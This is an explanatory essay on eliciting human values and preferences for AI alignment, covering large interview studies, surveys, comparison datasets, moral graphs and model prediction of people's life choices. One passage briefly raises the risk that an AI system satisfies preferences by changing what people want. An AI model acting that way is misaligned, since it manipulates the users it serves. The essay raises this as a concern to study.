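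These people had little reason to lie but may have misjudged how they would cope. On embarrassing subjects, social desirability bias adds further error, and list experiments have found it even in anonymous online surveys. Answers also depend on how researchers word and order the questions.

### Eighty thousand interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview about what they wanted from AI. A version of Claude asked set questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part within a week. The most common main wish was to do better work (18.8%), followed by personal growth or wellbeing (13.7%) and help with managing daily life (13.5%). People could raise more than one worry, and the most common were unreliable answers (26.7%), jobs and the economy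 (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%).

The follow-up questions are a good argument for interviews. Many people began by talking about productivity, then gave a different answer when Claude asked what it would make possible for them. Some who wanted AI to deal with their emails turned out to want more time with their families, but their logs might have contained only the emails. The follow-up may also encourage answers that sound good, since few people will say they want faster email so that they can watch more television.

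Interviews can also bring out mixed feelings. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. Their chat logs would contain plenty of evidence of the support, but perhaps none of the fear.

The wording probably affected the results too. Claude asked, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" The words "for you" may help explain why only 9.4% of people mainly wished for something that would benefit society, such as cures for diseases. Many answers about worries concerned society, but that question was broader, so the difference doesn't establish that people's hopes are more self-interested than their fears. The participants were also active Claude users talking to Claude, and the interview asked about their hopes before their worries.

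### What people mean by "truthful"

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 short answers from people in 75 countries about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, followed by friendliness and care, at 23%.

People who explained what they meant by truth wanted different things. Some wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, while others wanted claims backed by experts or reliable sources. A few wanted the model to tell them unpopular truths, even politically incorrect ones. If they asked whether a new diet drug is safe, people who trust experts would want to know what the regulators concluded, but people who want unpopular truths might distrust any answer that agrees with the regulators. A developer therefore can't work out which answer to give just by reading the 729 requests for truthfulness.

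Other requests conflicted. Of the 15% who mentioned how human a model should seem, 57% wanted it to be more human-like and 33% objected to the idea. Nobody asked for forgiveness, but this is weak evidence that nobody values it, because people answering an open question in about 40 words mention what is on their minds and leave out what they take for granted. The question also suggested that a model might behave differently in professional work and in storytelling, and many people repeated that distinction.

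Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also examined 50 chatbot conversations from the same project. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the user chose the reply with the most errors. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but a vote for a false answer isn't evidence that the user is indifferent to truth, because they may not have spotted the errors. Training on such votes would make the model less truthful, even though truthfulness is what people most often ask for.

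### Choosing from a narrow menu

Choosing between replies is easier than describing an ideal, but people can choose only from what researchers show them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Meta, measured how narrow that choice usually is. It surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, showing each person four replies to each of 20 everyday requests. Some replies reflected traditional or religious values and others secular ones. Another set emphasized either economic and physical security or individual self-expression.

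People's choices varied widely in all five countries. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models, whose English replies were almost all secular and self-expressive. Such replies matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four replies in the usual way, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time, compared with 60% when the researchers told it to write four replies representing diverse values.

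The 41% figure may make existing models look worse than they are. Each person answered only about 14 questions on these two contrasts, so some of the variation between people is due to chance. The main analysis also leaves out cases where someone chose the fourth reply, an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model.

Zhang and colleagues used the more varied replies to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. In 44% of the annotations, people also explained their choice. An explanation such as "this has nothing to do with my question" would help a developer interpret the dataset's votes against sustainability.

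### Preferences or reasons?

Better questions won't settle what an AI system should do when people say one thing and do another. Some people think it should follow the preferences people show in their behaviour. People live with the consequences of their choices, and a developer that overrides those choices in the name of deeper values may just be imposing its own. Someone who says they want to read more, but asks for television recommendations every evening, may be tired and entitled to watch television.

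There is also a mathematical argument for adding up people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain it before arguing against this approach. It relies on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that every person's preferences obey the standard axioms of rational choice, so that a utility function *Uᵢ* can represent them, and that people agree about the facts. Suppose also that the AI system obeys the axioms and prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Its own utility function must then be a weighted sum,

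*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *wₙUₙ*.

Under these assumptions, a system that follows any other rule must either break the axioms or sometimes go against a unanimous preference.

Neither the theorem nor behaviour determines the weights. Suppose one person gives option A a utility of 8 and option B a utility of 5, while another gives them 2 and 6. With equal weights, B wins 11 to 10. Doubling the first person's utilities would describe the same choices, but A would then win 18 to 16.

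Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more fundamentally that preferences are the product of people's values and reasons. Without the reasons, a model can't predict what someone would want in a new situation. A tenant who chooses a polite letter out of courtesy will probably want to be polite to a plumber too, but a tenant who is only afraid of eviction may not. Sometimes there may be no preference at all. A person deciding whether to stay poor in a democracy or move to a country with material security but no political freedom may prefer neither option and still not regard them as equally good. People can also adapt their preferences to oppressive or addictive conditions, and satisfying those preferences may then help keep the conditions in place.

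Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should instead follow norms that suit its role, and that everyone affected should negotiate and agree on those norms. A good assistant would admit uncertainty about what someone wants, leave hard choices to them, respect the values behind their requests and refuse to harm others. Suppose most users would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories. Adding up their preferences would favour this chatbot, but an agreed norm might let copyright holders veto it. The same users might accept the veto after thinking about how losing control of their work harms writers.

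Nobody can directly observe what people would accept on reflection, so a company could claim they would accept almost anything. Anthropic found that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

One compromise is to follow the preferences people would have if they were better informed. This works for a person with flu who wants antibiotics. It doesn't help when someone takes up a new way of life and then wants different things, because neither the old preferences nor the new ones are necessarily better informed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people partly form their preferences while using AI, so a system could satisfy them by changing what they want. Interviews by a chatbot could also change people's preferences.

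### Moral graphs

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) try to collect people's reasons directly. They define values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding criteria that are merely a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it feels intimate enough for a real conversation, but only the second criterion is a value under this definition.

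In one method, a chatbot shows the participant a difficult request, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what an AI should take into account when answering. If the participant replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks about a meaningful choice they have made and what they paid attention to. It then summarises the answer on a "values card." One card might be about encouraging the girl to make her own choice, and another about helping her find people with more life experience. A single reply could do both, although people who hold those two values might vote for opposite abortion policies.

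Participants then compare cards and say which is wiser for that situation. Card B is wiser than card A if someone who learns to choose by B no longer needs A, perhaps because B makes clear what mattered about A. These judgements form a network called a *moral graph*, with links from each card to wiser ones.

The researchers tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive requests. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value didn't rank first. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highly without anyone naming those people as experts.

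This is promising, but feeling well represented doesn't prove that a card is accurate, especially when a language model wrote it. One participant in *AI and My Values* came to agree with a model's mistaken rating after reading its explanation. Some of the agreement may also come from excluding slogans. Someone who thinks abortion is murder has a belief about what other people may do, which a card about how that person makes choices could leave out. Klingefjord and colleagues didn't train a model on the graph, so it is unclear how such a model would behave.

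### Joining survey answers to behaviour

Researchers can use survey answers without assuming they are accurate. Méango and colleagues use them to sort people into types. For example, a job-seeker who reports a 90% chance of taking a job at any wage is a different type from one who reports 90% for a high wage and 10% for a low one, even if both are exaggerating. The researchers then compare how people of the same type actually behave.

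Suppose a company wants to know whether people ask its chatbot about symptoms because they have no doctor. It surveys users about how likely they would be to ask with and without a doctor, and sorts them into wary and keen users. It then links their answers to their logs:

| Type | Share of users | Have no doctor | Asked, of those with a doctor | Asked, of those without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary | 60% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
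| Keen | 40% | 40% | 40% | 50% |

Of the users without a doctor, 42% asked about symptoms, compared with 19% of those with one. The gap is 23 points overall but only 10 within each type of user. The other 13 points arise because keen users, who ask more, are less likely to have a doctor. The method works only if the survey answers capture everything that affects both whether people have a doctor and whether they ask.

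Often the survey and the logs cover different people. The company would then know that 42% of users without a doctor asked, but not how many of them were wary or keen. If *a* is the share who asked among wary users without a doctor, and *b* is the same share among keen ones, the company knows only that

0.27*a* + 0.73*b* = 0.42,

because 27% of the users without a doctor are wary. The share of all users who would ask if nobody had a doctor is 0.6*a* + 0.4*b*. With linked data, this comes to 32%. Without the link, it could be anything from 23% to 68%. Assuming that keen users ask at least as often as wary ones narrows the range to between 23% and 42%. Méango and colleagues derive such limits for much more general cases. Linking the data, as Anthropic did with its survey of Claude users, removes this uncertainty.

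In the survey of older Americans, sorting people by their stated answers barely changed the estimate based on behaviour. This suggests that hypothetical bias explains more of the difference from the 24 points than hidden differences between healthy and unhealthy people do.

### Asking someone about an inferred value

A developer can infer a value from one person's log and then ask that person whether the inference is right. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot 15 times in six months for help avoiding her brother. She wants excuses to miss two birthdays and Christmas, and a reply to a voicemail. A model might infer that she values her independence more than her family. But her brother may have been cruel to her, or she may want to keep her children away from him because he drinks. She also asks for every message to be kind, and twice asks for ideas for presents for his son, which suggests that she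 does care about family.

With her permission, the chatbot could show her these messages, including the ones about presents, and ask what matters to her when she decides whether to see him. It should offer its own guess only after she has answered, to avoid leading her, and should present it alongside other explanations and the option to choose none of them.

If she accepts the inference, the chatbot still needs to ask how far it applies, since she may want distance from her brother but not from her mother. She might correct it instead, saying, "I want him in my life, but not when he's drinking." The chatbot could then suggest meeting him for breakfast the next time she asks for an excuse. If she rejects the inference, it may be wrong, or right but embarrassing to admit. Either way, she hasn't endorsed the value, so the chatbot shouldn't act on it.

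The value of her agreement depends on how readily people accept wrong guesses. Suppose half of a model's inferences are right and people accept 90% of the right ones. If they also accept 40% of the wrong ones, the chance that an accepted inference is right is

0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.20) ≈ 69%.

If volunteers accept only 10% of the wrong guesses, the figure is 90%. Developers could measure how often volunteers accept wrong guesses by telling them that some will be decoys, then mixing in guesses based on other people's logs. They could also ask again a month later, when the volunteers are in a different mood.

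### Can a model answer on people's behalf?

If a model could predict people's answers, developers might not have to ask so many questions. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of invented life stories that differed in income, age at death, career, family and other details. They asked 2,907 Americans which life they would prefer for themselves, and gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's leading model. The human results were unpublished at the time, so GPT-5.4 couldn't have learned them in training.

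| Comparison | Correlation | Same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Two different people | 0.22 | 61% |
| A person and GPT-5.4, answering directly | 0.33 | 66% |
| A person and GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 0.36 | 68% |
| The same person, four weeks later | 0.49 | 74% |

GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, partly because its answers were more consistent. People behaved as though they were choosing at random about 30% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 picked the life most people truly preferred in 86% of pairs when it answered directly and 92% when it reasoned first, though both estimates are imprecise. On average, about 20% of people truly preferred the less popular life, and a model that follows the majority will be wrong about what those people prefer.

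Predicting people's choices was also different from measuring how much they care about things. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, its weights relative to income were about 45% higher than people's for a long life and about 31% lower for hardship at work. Neither difference was statistically significant. Reasoning first made it better at predicting people's choices, but it then put more than twice as much weight on a long life as people did, a statistically significant difference.

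Abdel Haq and colleagues also told GPT-5.4 each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and in another version added their answers to eight questions about attitudes to work, money, risk and similar subjects. Neither version helped much. The researchers suggest using models to complement surveys, for example by trying out questions cheaply before asking people. Their test compares GPT-5.4 only with which life people say they would choose, so the results don't establish whether it could predict who would actually take a better-paid job that might shorten their life.
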